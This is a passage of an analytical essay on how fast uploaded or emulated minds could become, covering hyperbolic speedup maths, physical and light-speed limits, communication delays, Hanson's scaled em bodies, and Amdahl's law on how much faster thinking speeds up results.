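**k = 2^(s/2)**

Putting this into the formula and integrating from zero to s gives

**t = ∫ 2^(−s/2) ds = (2/ln 2)(1 − 2^(−s/2))**

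As s increases, the last term shrinks towards zero, and t approaches 2/ln 2, or about 2.885 years, without ever reaching it. Calling that limit T and rearranging gives the speed and the subjective time at any external moment:

**k = T/(T − t)**

**s = T ln(T/(T − t))**

So k grows exponentially in subjective time and hyperbolically in external time. Every doubling takes the same subjective time, but only half as much external time as the doubling before it. As a result, k is finite at every subjective date but becomes infinite at a particular external date.

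Yudkowsky's 2008 post reaches the same result without the constants, as dy/dt = e^y, where y is subjective time. It uses a doubling time of eighteen months, which lowers the limit to 26 months. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, starts from the same relationship, but with "world knowledge" in place of subjective time. Each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, and computers add to knowledge in proportion to their speed.

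Porter came close to this derivation. After trying to integrate a hyperbolic function, Porter warned readers against it because the integral of √(x² − a²) is messy. That expression describes a hyperbola, but the one needed here is T/(T − t). Its integral is a simple logarithm, which gives Porter's 40 subjective years at k = 2²⁰.

#### Endless subjective time before a fixed date

In the smooth version, an endless subjective life fits into less than three external years. Each time half the remaining external period passes, k doubles and the minds live through two more subjective years. Half of the remaining period is always left, so this can repeat without end. About 25 external hours remain after 20 subjective years, 87 seconds after 40, and 81 billionths of a second after 100. Even then, the minds have as much subjective time ahead of them as when they started. As Hutter observes, they would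 see the outside world slow towards a halt.

An infinite number of computer generations can fit into a finite external time even if the speed doesn't double with each one. According to Ord, Moravec worked out how quickly the speed must grow for this to happen. Suppose each generation takes two subjective years to design its successor. If the speeds go 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the external times add up to 3.3 years. If they go 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the total grows without limit, so the speed never becomes infinite, but k still reaches a million after about 29 external years.

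### How far the doubling could go

Physics almost certainly rules out the infinite speed that the mathematics allows. Chalmers points out that relativity and quantum mechanics, if correct, make it impossible, and that a finite supply of energy would make it impossible even in a classical universe. The speed of light alone sets a severe limit. The fastest nerve fibres carry a signal across a brain in about a millisecond. After a subjective century of doubling, k would be about 10¹⁵, and an upload would have to pass the same signal in a billionth of a billionth of a second. Light travels about a quarter of a nanometre in that time, so the mind would have to be about the size of an atom.

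The minds would therefore reach the speed limit early in their own history. The subjective time needed to reach a given speed grows only with the logarithm of that speed, so even a limit of 10¹⁵ times the original speed is 100 subjective years away. After reaching the limit, the minds would continue at a constant speed. With a millionfold limit, they would reach full speed after 40 subjective years, then experience a million subjective years in the next external year.

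Porter's message prompted an argument about whether there is any such limit. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: COMP/MISC*, replied that he didn't think there was any limit superhuman minds couldn't work around. He called it "ridiculous", though fun, to model a Singularity with mathematics, and suggested treating Porter's calculation as a lower limit on the amount of computing done. Sandberg (1997) objected the next day that this implies there are no real natural laws, since a clever enough mind could get round any of them. He added that Yudkowsky was welcome to build a faster-than-light drive if he had never met a limit he couldn't get round.

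Sandberg had the stronger argument. Porter's result isn't a lower limit if the doublings become harder or stop. The four-year figure that Yudkowsky had published two months earlier was also itself a mathematical model of a Singularity. By 2008 Yudkowsky accepted that nobody can do infinite computation in finite time unless physical law is very different from what physicists now believe.

One exotic way Porter had considered to get past the limits of ordinary matter was to make new universes, fill them with computers and connect them by wormholes. If every universe produced a billion others each billion years, total computing power would double about every 30 million years. But signals would take longer and longer to cross the growing network, so Porter expected any mind spread across all of it to slow down, which means its k would fall.

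The argument still has value if speed has a finite limit. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human thought is anywhere near the physical maximum, so speed might still rise enormously in a short time. Hutter judges that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that reaching those limits would be a reasonable approximation to a true singularity. In a 2009 survey, Sandberg compares growth models that reach infinity to theories of gravity, which remain useful although they contain infinities. An infinity in a growth model probably marks the point where something the model leaves out becomes dominant.

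#### Faster chips and faster minds

Better hardware also might not keep making an individual mind faster. Leitl (1996), in another reply to the original message, denied that computer power was doubling every two years and complained that memory bandwidth was hardly rising. He expected progress to come in jumps and then stall until nanotechnology arrived. His judgment was premature, since chips went on improving for decades. But the clock speeds of ordinary processors largely levelled off in the mid-2000s, and most of the later gains came from doing more things at once.

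Moore's law is strictly about the number of transistors on a chip, as a commenter reminded Yudkowsky in 2008. Extra transistors can still speed up a brain emulation if the computer has been simulating the brain's parts one after another, and Yudkowsky supposes in his post that the uploads aren't yet running on fully parallel machines. Once every part of the emulated brain has its own circuits, more parallel hardware can run more minds but can't make any of them think faster. From then on the explosion would resemble Solomonoff's, with k fixed and the population growing.

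### Doublings that need external time

Building a faster computer also requires testing materials, building factories and making the chips, and those jobs don't automatically speed up with the designers. Yudkowsky avoids this problem in his 2008 post by assuming that the whole economy, including customers and investors, runs on the new chips, and that robots provide sensors and hands that speed up as well. He calls the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and uses it only to illustrate strong feedback.

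The post shows that a delay matters much less if its length is fixed in subjective time. Suppose progress stalls until researchers have thought about a problem for ten subjective years. If they are already 1,024 times faster than humans, the stall lasts three and a half days of external time. A stall of ten external years, for example because a material has to age, would last 10,240 subjective years.

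Even a short external delay changes the result if it recurs with every doubling. The next table adds such a delay to Yudkowsky's original series, in which each doubling takes two subjective years of research at the starting speed.

| External delay per doubling | External time to k = 1,000,000 | Subjective time lived | Infinite speed at a finite date? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 years | 40 years | Yes, if the doublings never stop |
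| One day | 4 years and 20 days | about 2,900 years | No |
| One month | 5 years and 8 months | about 87,000 years | No |
| One year | 24 years | about 1.05 million years | No |

With a delay of one month per doubling, the research still takes 40 subjective years, and the researchers spend the other 87,000 waiting for their hardware unless somebody pauses them. The final doubling alone takes almost 44,000 subjective years. By then the rule of two subjective years per doubling no longer holds, and computers double in speed about once every wall-clock month. Similarly, under Amdahl's law in computing, the part of any task that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole task can get.

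Ord generalizes this. He calls the time one pass through the feedback loop takes the generation time. If the generation time can never fall below some minimum, however small, then only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, no matter how much it improves on the last, so nothing becomes infinite by a particular date.

If Tₙ is the duration of the nth generation and ΔAₙ is the improvement it makes, capability becomes infinite at a finite date only if the sum of all the Tₙ is finite and the sum of all the ΔAₙ is infinite. Yudkowsky's series meets both conditions, since its generation times add up to four years while the speed keeps doubling. If the generation times instead shrink as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their sum is infinite, and capability stays finite at every finite date, however large the improvement per generation. If they shrink slightly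 faster, as 1/n^1.01, their sum is finite, and even improvements that dwindle as 1/n are enough to make capability infinite at a finite date.

Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. If each generation took a year, and successive generations multiplied speed by 2, 4, 16 and so on, the average time per doubling would fall towards zero. But ten years would still contain only ten generations, and speed would still be finite at the end of them.

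Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A successor to the light-based process that prints today's most advanced chips might take decades to design, and a better way of training AI models takes months. Some improvement loops take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that surrounds it, but they improve only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of gains. He therefore expects growth to speed up while generation times are falling, become a fast exponential once those times reach their minimum, and finally level off.

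That objection is much stronger against infinite speed than against very high speed. In the table, a delay of one day per doubling rules out the singularity but postpones the millionfold mind by less than three weeks. The length of the minimum delay therefore matters more in practice than its existence, and Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times. He also warns that even without an explosion, AI research going just ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into each year and could be dangerous.

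### Endless subjective time in cosmology

Physicists have proposed two other ways to fit endless subjective time into a universe with limits. In *Time Without End* (1979), Freeman Dyson let minds slow down forever. Dyson assumed that a living thing could in principle work at any temperature, with all its processes running in proportion to that temperature. Subjective time is then

**u(t) = f ∫ θ(t′) dt′**

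where θ is the mind's temperature and the integral runs from the start of its life to time t. Dyson set f at 1/300 per kelvin-second, so that a mind at 300 kelvin, close to human body temperature, has about one moment of consciousness per second. In effect, k equals θ/300, and a mind at 3 kelvin has a k of one-hundredth.

Cooling a mind reduces its energy use by a larger factor than its subjective time. Each moment uses energy in proportion to the temperature, and moments come less often in the cold, so power is proportional to the square of k. Suppose a mind's k falls as 1/(1 + t), with t in years. It lives through 4.6 subjective years in the first century and 13.8 in the first million years, and the total grows without limit. Over infinite time, it uses only as much energy as it would in one year at full speed.

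Dyson found that a mind couldn't follow this schedule indefinitely, because it has to get rid of waste heat. The heat it can radiate falls with the cube of the temperature, while the heat it produces falls only with the square, so below a certain temperature it would overheat. He proposed that the mind hibernate, thinking in short bursts and radiating the heat during longer and longer sleeps. Its subjective time would still add up to infinity.

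The main objection is that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, as astronomers discovered in 1998. Physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued in 2000 that this defeats Dyson's plan. If the acceleration continues at a steady rate, empty space has a minimum temperature of roughly 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and nothing can cool itself below that. Every irreversible step of thought then uses at least a fixed amount of energy, so a finite supply allows only a finite number of steps.

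In Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory, by contrast, minds speed up as the universe collapses. Tipler supposed that the collapse would be uneven, heating some directions much more than others, and that life could draw energy from the growing temperature differences. If thinking speed rises at least in inverse proportion to the time left, an infinite amount of subjective time passes before the end, by the same mathematics as in Yudkowsky's smooth case. Sandberg's survey describes the final state as arriving in finite proper time (time on a clock carried along with the collapse) but not in finite subjective time.

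In Tipler's universe, every clock stops at the final moment, and as Sandberg notes, there is no "after". Yudkowsky's minds would share a world with ordinary clocks that kept running, so someone outside could ask what they were doing a day after the four years ended. The mathematics assigns no subjective moment to that day, so it can't be used to answer the question. Tipler's scenario avoids this problem but requires the universe to collapse, which would never happen if its expansion kept speeding up.

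## What fast minds and slow observers would each notice

Hutter calls the software minds that take part in a speedup "insiders" and the ordinary humans who watch it "outsiders". Outsiders still live at k = 1 however fast the insiders become, and the two groups would experience the same events very differently. What each group notices depends on whether the minds speed up alone or their surroundings speed up too.

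### Insiders and outsiders

As with the Game of Life, a virtual world and its inhabitants can speed up together without the inhabitants noticing. Suppose k rises overnight from 10 to 1,000. Breakfast still takes twenty subjective minutes, but on the wall clock it now takes 1.2 seconds instead of two minutes. The inhabitants could notice the change only by observing the outside world, where people would appear to move a hundred times more slowly than the day before. Hutter adds that these people would seem slower "but not dumber".

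If only the minds speed up, their surroundings seem to slow down, as the falling mug did. According to Hutter, a mind that speeds up alone receives less information per subjective hour but has more time to think about it, so its decisions become better reasoned but less well informed. Speeding up only the surroundings has the opposite effect. Hutter gives the example of a worker held up by slow colleagues. If the colleagues sped up, the worker would get more done, and to the worker, this would feel the same as slowing down themselves. Without an outside clock, nobody could tell which side had changed speed.

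Outsiders would see activity too fast to follow. At k = 1,000, two uploads finish a five-minute conversation in 0.3 seconds. Hutter expects outsiders to record such activity and replay it in slow motion, with a growing lag. One external day of an upload's life at this speed would take 2.7 years to watch at a natural pace, so even a viewer who never slept would fall another 999 days of footage behind each day. If k kept rising, the recording equipment would eventually fail to keep up, and outsiders could measure only crude physical properties, such as the heat the computers gave off.

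Hutter suspects that the activity would eventually look like random noise to outsiders, because insiders have good reasons to compress their data and perfectly compressed data is indistinguishable from noise. But this part of the argument has little to do with speed. A compressed film file already looks much like noise, and anyone with the right software can play it. Outsiders would need the insiders' decoding software as well as slower playback.

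Insiders could also slow down for a conversation, or pass on information at whatever rate outsiders can absorb. For an insider who stayed at full speed, a ten-second spoken question would last 2.8 subjective hours at k = 1,000 and 116 subjective days at k = 1,000,000, while the person asking it would seem to get an immediate answer. The two also couldn't hear each other's voices without adjusting the speed. A voice with a pitch of 200 vibrations per second would reach an upload running at k = 1,000 as one vibration every five subjective seconds, far too low to hear. The upload's voice, played through a loudspeaker at full speed, would be ten times higher than the highest pitch people can hear.

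Hutter compares a speedup that becomes infinite at a fixed date to a black hole in reverse. An astronaut who falls into a black hole reaches the centre in a finite time by their own watch, but distant observers see the fall slow down and never see it finish. In the speed explosion, the insiders experience endless time during the finite period it takes the outsiders' clock to reach the fixed date.

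### How speed stretches distance

Insiders could still notice a speedup through the delay in messages between their computers, because no signal can travel faster than light. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) imagines that computers have taken over most of the inhabited universe and joined it into one network. Although everything in the network speeds up equally, a message between two fixed places takes the same external time as before, so a faster mind lives through more subjective time while it waits. The two places therefore seem to move apart, and the "cyber universe" expands.

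The size of this effect is easy to calculate. If two minds are a distance d apart and c is the speed of light, a message and its reply take 2d/c external seconds, which is k times as many subjective seconds. Setting this equal to the longest delay the minds will tolerate, in subjective seconds, gives the greatest distance between them:

**d = c × delay / (2k)**

With a tolerable delay of two subjective seconds, the twos cancel, and d is the distance light travels in one second divided by k. That is 300 kilometres at k = 1,000 and 300 metres at k = 1,000,000.

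| k | Reply within 0.1 subjective seconds | Reply within 2 subjective seconds | Reply within a subjective day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15,000 km | 300,000 km | 13 billion km |
| 1,000 | 15 km | 300 km | 13 million km |
| 1,000,000 | 15 m | 300 m | 13,000 km |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.5 cm | 30 cm | 13 km |

The first two columns of distances use limits that different authors proposed. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson says that emulations can meet comfortably in virtual reality if signal delays are shorter than their reaction times, and that kilo-ems must therefore be within 15 kilometres of each other. The formula gives the same distance for a delay of a tenth of a second. The two-second limit comes from Keith Henson, an early campaigner for space settlement, who wanted a standard for telephone conversation. All these distances assume that signals travel at the full speed of light. Light in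 glass fibre is about a third slower, which would reduce 300 metres to 200.

A large virtual world could hide the delays only by making everyone wait for the slowest signal, which limits how fast the whole world can run. Suppose its computers are spread across a city 30 kilometres wide, and every inhabitant must get replies within 0.1 subjective seconds. The formula allows a k of at most 500. Above that speed, the inhabitants could detect the speedup without seeing the outside world, because friends running on computers across the city would take noticeably longer to answer. Hutter's uniform speedup therefore goes unnoticed only while the hardware is compact enough for its speed.

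Moravec's expansion is very large at high speeds. A mind sped up a millionfold would feel it waited as long for a reply from the far side of the Earth as people today would wait for one from a spacecraft more than four times as far away as Neptune. Moravec also expects engineers to keep packing more data and activity into the space between any two points. He compares the result to the steady-state theory of the universe, an abandoned rival to the Big Bang in which new matter appears as space expands, keeping the density constant.

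#### How many minds could talk to each other

In *Upload/Download*, a mailing-list post that reproduces his 2012 article, Henson (2024) uses the 300-metre limit to estimate a population of uploads. He puts them in a hollow sphere 300 metres across, deep in the ocean for cooling. Each upload's computer fills a cube ten centimetres on a side, and the cubes cover the sphere's surface in a single layer. The surface is about 283,000 square metres, and each square metre has room for 100 cubes, so 28 million uploads could live there.

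Each would use 20 kilowatts, a thousand times the power of a human brain. A litre of seawater per second would carry the heat away and warm by about 5°C. The community would use about 565 gigawatts (Henson gives 540), roughly a sixth of the world's average electricity generation today.

The surface shrinks with the square of the speed k, so each tenfold increase cuts the population by a factor of 100. The community could have 2.8 billion members at k = 100,000, but only 2,800 at k = 100,000,000. Henson calls this a "physics-enforced oligarchy" and asks whether people would move from a slower "slum" to a faster, smaller and more exclusive community.

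These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. With Hanson's stricter limit of 0.1 seconds, the millionfold sphere would be 15 metres across and hold only about 70,000 uploads. Denser hardware could increase that number by far more than the stricter limit reduces it. Moravec estimates that a city of a million people, including their bodies and surroundings, would take 10²⁴ bits of storage, and supposes that 100 atoms could hold one bit. If the atoms were carbon, the city would weigh about two kilograms and fit into half a litre. Its inhabitants could reach a k of over 100 million before they noticed any delay across town. But this estimate covers only storage, and the heat from running a million minds at that speed would probably set a much lower limit.

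Henson also calculates the subjective wait for replies from further away at k = 1,000,000, and most of his figures are too high:

| Distance | Henson's wait for a reply | Recalculated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The other side of the Earth | 3 days | 1.5 days |
| The Moon | 2 months | 1 month |
| The far side of the Earth's orbit | 2,169 years | 63 years |
| A spacecraft 10 light-years away | 20 million years | 20 million years |

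The third error weakens his argument. Henson once took seriously the idea of surrounding the Sun with computers, but gave it up partly because two thousand years seemed too long for a single society to wait for an answer. At a millionfold speedup, the wait is actually 63 years, which is awkward, but an upload could easily live through it. He also recalls that Magellan's expedition was out of touch for three years. At the same speedup, a three-year wait for a reply corresponds to a distance of about 14 million kilometres, or 37 times the distance to the Moon. His argument does hold at k = 100,000,000, a speed Henson thinks may be possible, because a reply from across the Earth's orbit would then take 6,300 subjective years.

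### Bodies that shrink as minds speed up

An upload acting in the physical world needs a body that can keep up with its mind. In the magazine Extropy (1994), Hanson proposed making the body smaller in proportion to the speed of the mind. A limb a tenth as long can swing through the same angle in a tenth of the time without its tip moving any faster, so a smaller body can match a faster mind without putting more strain on its materials.

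Hanson's worked example is a human-shaped body about seven millimetres tall with a mind about 260 times faster than a person's. He assumes that running a brain at ordinary speed takes 10¹⁵ instructions per second and 10¹⁵ bits of memory, and that this one runs on Drexler's tiny mechanical computers. The brain would then fit inside the head and use about 16 watts.

That is about as much power as a human brain uses, but this body would weigh about four milligrams. Hanson says such uploads would "glow like Tinkerbell in air", or might live underwater to stay cool. A rough calculation supports the glow, since if the body could lose heat only by radiation, its surface would have to reach about 1,500°C, close to the melting point of iron.

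Hanson notes that gravity would also seem much weaker to someone that small and fast. If the upload dropped a mug scaled to its size from the equivalent of one metre at human scale, the mug would take seven subjective seconds to land, compared with 0.45 seconds for a person. Hanson also expects eyesight to get worse. A pupil 260 times narrower would blur anything smaller than about three degrees across, six times the width of the full moon. It would also let in 260² times less light, and each subjective second would last 1/260 of a second of wall-clock time, so the eye would collect about 18 million times less light per subjective second.

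For comfort, uploads might live among miniature trees and houses under an artificial sun that rose every five and a half minutes. Billions of uploads could fit in one high-rise building, given enough power and cooling. Alternatively, a brain could stay in one place and control a distant body by radio, but the distance formula would apply to every movement.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson keeps the same scaling and gives a kilo-em a body about a millimetre tall. The rule fails at a million-fold speedup. The body would be less than two thousandths of a millimetre tall, about the length of a bacterium, and its head would be far too small to hold Hanson's 10¹⁵ bits even at one atom per bit. Most of his ems avoid the problem by working in virtual offices.

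#### When speed is worth paying for

Since an em's running cost is roughly proportional to its speed, a kilo-em costs a thousand times as much per external hour as an em at human speed, but the same per subjective hour. The extra speed is wasted only when the em has to wait. If a kilo-em waits one minute for a human colleague to answer a question, its owner pays for nearly 17 subjective hours of idle time, unless someone pauses it or gives it other work.

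The Extropy article applies this to the first uploads. Most of their colleagues would be ordinary people, and most equipment would suit human speeds, so running much faster "may not be worth the cost of the faster hardware". As more uploads joined the workforce, whole communities could agree on a higher speed and stop waiting for slower people. In the later book, ems gather at a few standard speeds, each about eight times faster than the one below, and cities may have separate districts for different speeds. Hanson's best estimate, given on The Jim Rutt Show podcast, is that ems would typically run about 1,000 times faster than people.

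Distance also affects that choice. Ems slower than kilo-ems can meet anyone in a city through virtual reality without moving their brains. Faster ems can only meet comfortably within a range of less than 15 kilometres, which excludes some of the city. A half-hour drive takes a kilo-em three subjective weeks, so Hanson expects ems to make most goods very close to where they use them and to find space travel very unattractive.

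### Isolation and boredom

Jacob Cannell, a blogger on the forum LessWrong, thinks delays like these would break up civilization. In *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* (2011), he divides the time a message takes by the time a neuron takes to fire, about a millisecond. For prehistoric people, whose messengers needed months to cross a continent, the ratio was over a billion. Today a message can cross the world in 200 to 300 milliseconds, so the ratio is only a few hundred. Cannell argues that cultures and languages drift apart when the ratio is high, because groups invent new ideas faster than they can share them, and converge when it is low.

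A millionfold speedup would raise the modern ratio to over 100 million, which Cannell compares to that of the Roman Empire or America before the telegraph. A billionfold speedup would bring back prehistoric conditions. He concludes that world governments and modern markets would be unlikely or impossible at such speeds.

The comparison with Rome is too pessimistic. At k = 1,000,000, even a message that takes 300 milliseconds to arrive takes only three and a half subjective days. The Pony Express took about ten days to carry a letter across part of North America, and Roman letters often took weeks. The comparison is more convincing at k = 1,000,000,000, where the same message would take over nine subjective years.

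Cannell expects fast minds to find the physical universe "too slow and boring" and to spend most of their time in simulated worlds that keep pace with them. At k = 1,000,000, for example, a person's twenty-minute walk to work lasts 38 subjective years, though how long it would feel to such a mind is a separate question.

Several readers replied that a fast mind need not be impatient. One pointed out that it would also live a million times longer, which could make up for the longer waits. Another said that if they got bored watching a bullet cross a room, they would "just go to sleep for a few milliseconds". A mind could also slow down for a journey to the stars, so that at k = 0.001, a voyage of 44 years would take 16 subjective days. Others saw no reason why an AI should mind waiting if its goals had nothing to do with waiting.

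These replies seem right about boredom. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* makes a similar point by contrasting an upload with people in a room where time runs 365 times faster, who can't communicate with anyone outside until their year is over. To an upload running at the same speed, a web page that loads in one second would seem to take about six minutes, but the upload could do something else meanwhile or slow down to real time. However, faster minds elsewhere keep working during a slowdown, so a mind that often slows down to talk to distant friends gives up some of the advantage of being fast.

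#### Latency and bandwidth

Another commenter accused Cannell of confusing latency, the time a message takes to arrive, with bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry per second. Cannell answered that he had discussed both, and that a speedup makes both worse in subjective terms. That is true, but engineers can add bandwidth by laying more cable, while the speed of light sets a minimum latency.

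At k = 1,000,000, a connection that carries a billion bits per external second carries only a thousand per subjective second, so a novel of 500,000 characters takes a little over a subjective hour to download. A million such connections would transfer it in a few thousandths of a subjective second, but if the novel is stored on the other side of the world, the first word still arrives at least a day and a half of subjective time after the request. Cannell therefore suggests that a fast mind should keep its own copy of most of the internet.

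Cannell's largest bandwidth figure is also wrong. He says that sending a whole mind across the Atlantic would take about ten external seconds, or "hundreds of thousands" of subjective years at a billionfold speedup. At that speedup, ten seconds is only 317 subjective years. A commenter had noticed that an earlier version of the post gave 30,000 subjective years per second instead of 30, and Cannell corrected that line but apparently not the figure based on it. His estimates of 10¹⁴ bytes for a mind and eight trillion bits per second for the cables give 100 seconds, or about 3,200 subjective years.

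The distinction weakens Cannell's comparison with ancient empires. A reader observed that a month's delay was a small problem for ancient people compared with the cost of sending a messenger and how little one could carry. A fair comparison would give them large numbers of full-time messengers crossing continents. Another reader expected distant minds to send longer messages, as letter-writers have always done. With enough bandwidth, a slow exchange could still carry whole libraries, and cultures that share libraries might drift apart much less than Cannell predicts. Decisions that need many quick replies would still have to be made locally.

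One commenter pointed out that something similar already happens in financial markets. Trading programs act so fast that prices can change before news of them has travelled more than a few kilometres. Henson quotes a talk by the technologist Kevin Slavin about firms that were hollowing out buildings in Lower Manhattan to put their computers near the point where internet cables enter the city. In Slavin's account, a trading program loses if it is five microseconds behind, the time light takes to travel 1.5 kilometres. People already pay large sums to shorten the distance between these fast programs, though the programs aren't minds and have no k.

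#### Whether fast minds would leave for the stars

Cannell suggests that advanced civilizations shrink inwards instead of spreading through space, which would help explain why nobody has seen any aliens. When readers took this as a claim about impatience, he replied that he hadn't meant to imply that faster minds would care less about the distant future, and that his argument was economic. A starship would take centuries to double a population, while better computers could do so in a few years or less.

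This reply makes the speedup nearly irrelevant to the choice between better computers and starships. As Cannell acknowledges, a higher speedup k lengthens the subjective wait for both by the same factor. If computers double a population in two external years and starships take two hundred, computers are a hundred times faster at any k.

The comparison holds only while computers keep improving. One commenter argued that minds sped up a millionfold would soon exhaust those improvements by the outside clock, and could then grow only by acquiring more matter and energy. The first civilization to reach other stars would then have a lasting advantage, and only one group would need to be willing to make the trip. Cannell doubted there was any final limit and suggested that later civilizations might create new universes. The commenter's position requires much less new physics. If it is right, fast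 minds might stay at home only briefly by the outside clock, even if that time lasted millions of years for them.

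## Faster thinking and the pace of results

Besides waiting for distant replies, a fast mind has to wait for steps that faster thinking can't shorten, such as growing a crystal or watching a patient recover. Most projects include such steps. If a mind thinks k times faster, it finishes the thinking in 1/k of the time, but a crystal that takes a week to grow still takes a week, so the whole project speeds up by less than a factor of k.

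### When only the thinking speeds up

The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967, and engineers call it Amdahl's law. Let p be the share of a project's original duration that consists of thinking. If the thinking becomes k times faster and nothing else changes, the project takes (1 − p) + p/k of its original time. It therefore becomes S times faster, where

**S = 1/((1 − p) + p/k)**

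Suppose a project takes ten years, nine of thinking and one of experiments. A mind with a k of 1,000,000 finishes the thinking in under five minutes, but the experiments still take a year, so the results arrive only ten times sooner. An infinitely fast mind would save less than five minutes more. The next table gives S for other projects.

| Share of thinking | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
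| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

A mind that thinks a million times faster could deliver results even half a million times faster only if everything that doesn't speed up took no more than about a millionth of the original schedule, or about five minutes of a ten-year project.

The writer Kevin Kelly has made a similar objection to forecasts of explosive progress. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Kelly thinks faster thought can't speed up progress much because slower processes will soon hold it back. Amdahl's law supports this reasoning, but how much slower processes limit progress depends on p, the fraction of the work that faster thinking speeds up, which is close to 1 in pure mathematics and much lower in medicine.

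The law also assumes that the plan of work stays the same. A mind whose thinking takes almost no wall-clock time would probably think more before each experiment and run fewer of them. If extra thought made half the experiments in the ten-year project unnecessary, the project would take six months and S would be 20.

Amdahl was writing about extra processors, which speed up only work that can be done in parallel. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, explains this limit using the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. One processor needs about a million steps to add up a million numbers, but enough processors adding them in pairs need only 20 rounds. Extra processors help little in calculating how three bodies move under one another's gravity, because each moment depends on the last. A faster processor speeds up both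 calculations. The p for a faster mind can therefore be close to 1 in a project where the p for extra copies is close to zero.

### Bostrom's speed superintelligence

Pablo's *Speed superintelligence* summarises the definition in Bostrom's book: a "speed superintelligence" can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is an upload on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* reproduces his passage in which an upload at k = 10,000 reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Three seconds hold a little over eight subjective hours, about right for a book. The thesis figure is cautious, because a four-hour afternoon holds 40,000 subjective hours and a doctorate of four working years takes about 8,000, which the upload would finish in 48 minutes.

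That assumes a doctorate made up entirely of reading, thinking and writing. A philosopher with a library on the same computer might manage it, but a biologist whose thesis follows mice through a two-year lifespan would still need two external years, or 20,000 subjective ones. Bostrom's best-known figure, a millennium of intellectual work in one working day at k = 1,000,000, likewise refers only to thinking, which isn't the same as a thousand years of scientific progress.

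Even simple tasks can include waiting. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, says that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching in parallel would be only slightly faster than one. Speed does help more than numbers here, but the tenfold figure ignores page loading time. If loading takes up ten seconds of a one-minute search, the fast person needs 15 seconds and is only four times faster.

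### Drexler on experiments

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler expected experiments to slow fast designers less than one might think. His fast machines design molecular devices and can use molecular tools to test them, performing about a million actions for every one by a human hand. In terms of Amdahl's law, many of the experiments are then in the part of the project that speeds up.

The mechanical half of the argument holds up, but only at very small sizes. Sandberg, citing Drexler's later work, applies the rule behind Hanson's shrinking bodies, that smaller parts respond proportionally faster. An arm a million times faster than a 70-centimetre human one must be shorter than most bacteria, and a one-centimetre gripper would be only 70 times faster. (Sandberg's formula for the delay, counted in processor cycles, divides by the processor's frequency where it should multiply, since a faster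 processor goes through more cycles while it waits. His conclusion that the world is sluggish for fast controllers is still correct.)

Measurement is harder to speed up than movement. Sandberg points out that the world is dim and noisy to a fast sensor, because less light or sound arrives in each sampling interval. Suppose a glowing molecule sends a detector a million photons per external second. A mind at k = 1,000,000 receives one photon per subjective second. Photons arrive at random, so the mind needs about 10,000 of them, or nearly three subjective hours, to measure the brightness to within one per cent. Brighter light would shorten the wait if it didn't destroy the molecule.

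Tiny tools such as molecular arms also can't speed up a process that has its own pace. At k = 1,000,000, a human cell that divides once a day divides once every 2,740 subjective years.

Drexler's argument still makes a large difference. Suppose molecular tools speed up nearly all of the experiments in the ten-year project a millionfold, leaving only three and a half days of full-sized testing. The project then takes about three and a half days, so S rises from 10 to about 1,000, which is still a thousand times less than k. The spacesuit that Drexler's machines design in a morning might be such a case, if someone wanted to test it by wearing it for a few days before using it in space.

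### Sandberg on time compression

Sandberg uses "time compression" to mean that a given computation takes less and less time. The obvious benefit is productivity, since a faster process produces more per hour or frees time for something else. But he gives as much weight to the order of events, because a result can be worthless if it comes too late. Japan's earthquake warning system stops trains before the shaking reaches them, which works only because detection, transmission and reaction together take less time than the wave takes to arrive.

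The value of speed therefore often jumps at a threshold instead of rising steadily with k. A car's control unit has to decide whether to deploy the airbag within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. Electronics could do that by the early 1970s, and Sandberg says later speedups mostly made the decision more sophisticated.

For research, Sandberg borrows Bostrom's principle that the value of a discovery is the value of having the answer earlier than it would otherwise have arrived. In the ten-year project, a mind at k = 10 gets the answer 8.1 years early, and a mind at k = 1,000,000 gets it nine years early. The second mind is 100,000 times faster than the first but gets the answer only about 11 months sooner.

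Starting a long calculation later can even make it finish sooner. Sandberg cites a 1999 paper by Gottbrath and colleagues on how to schedule long calculations while computers keep improving. If computer speed doubles every two years, a job that would take ten years on today's machine finishes soonest, after about 6.5 years, if its owner waits 3.6 years and then runs it for 2.9 years on a new machine. Waiting only delays jobs that would take less than 2.9 years on today's machine.

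#### Physical limits

Sandberg thinks computers can become many orders of magnitude faster. Molecular parts that switched more than 10¹⁵ times a second would break up, because each switch would take more energy than the bonds holding the molecule together. He puts current computers about five orders of magnitude below that limit. This fits the clock speeds of ordinary processors, which run at a few billion cycles a second. But the fastest individual switches he mentions already work in about a trillionth of a second, only three orders of magnitude below the limit. The ultimate limit for a one-kilogram, one-litre computer is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. At that speed, its matter would resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang.

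Communication speed has far less room to improve than computing speed, since signals already travel at or near the speed of light. Sandberg expects delays in receiving information, more than slow computing, to limit how soon a fast system can make a good decision. A mind that decides before the evidence arrives is still guessing, however much subjective time it has spent thinking.

#### Loss of human control

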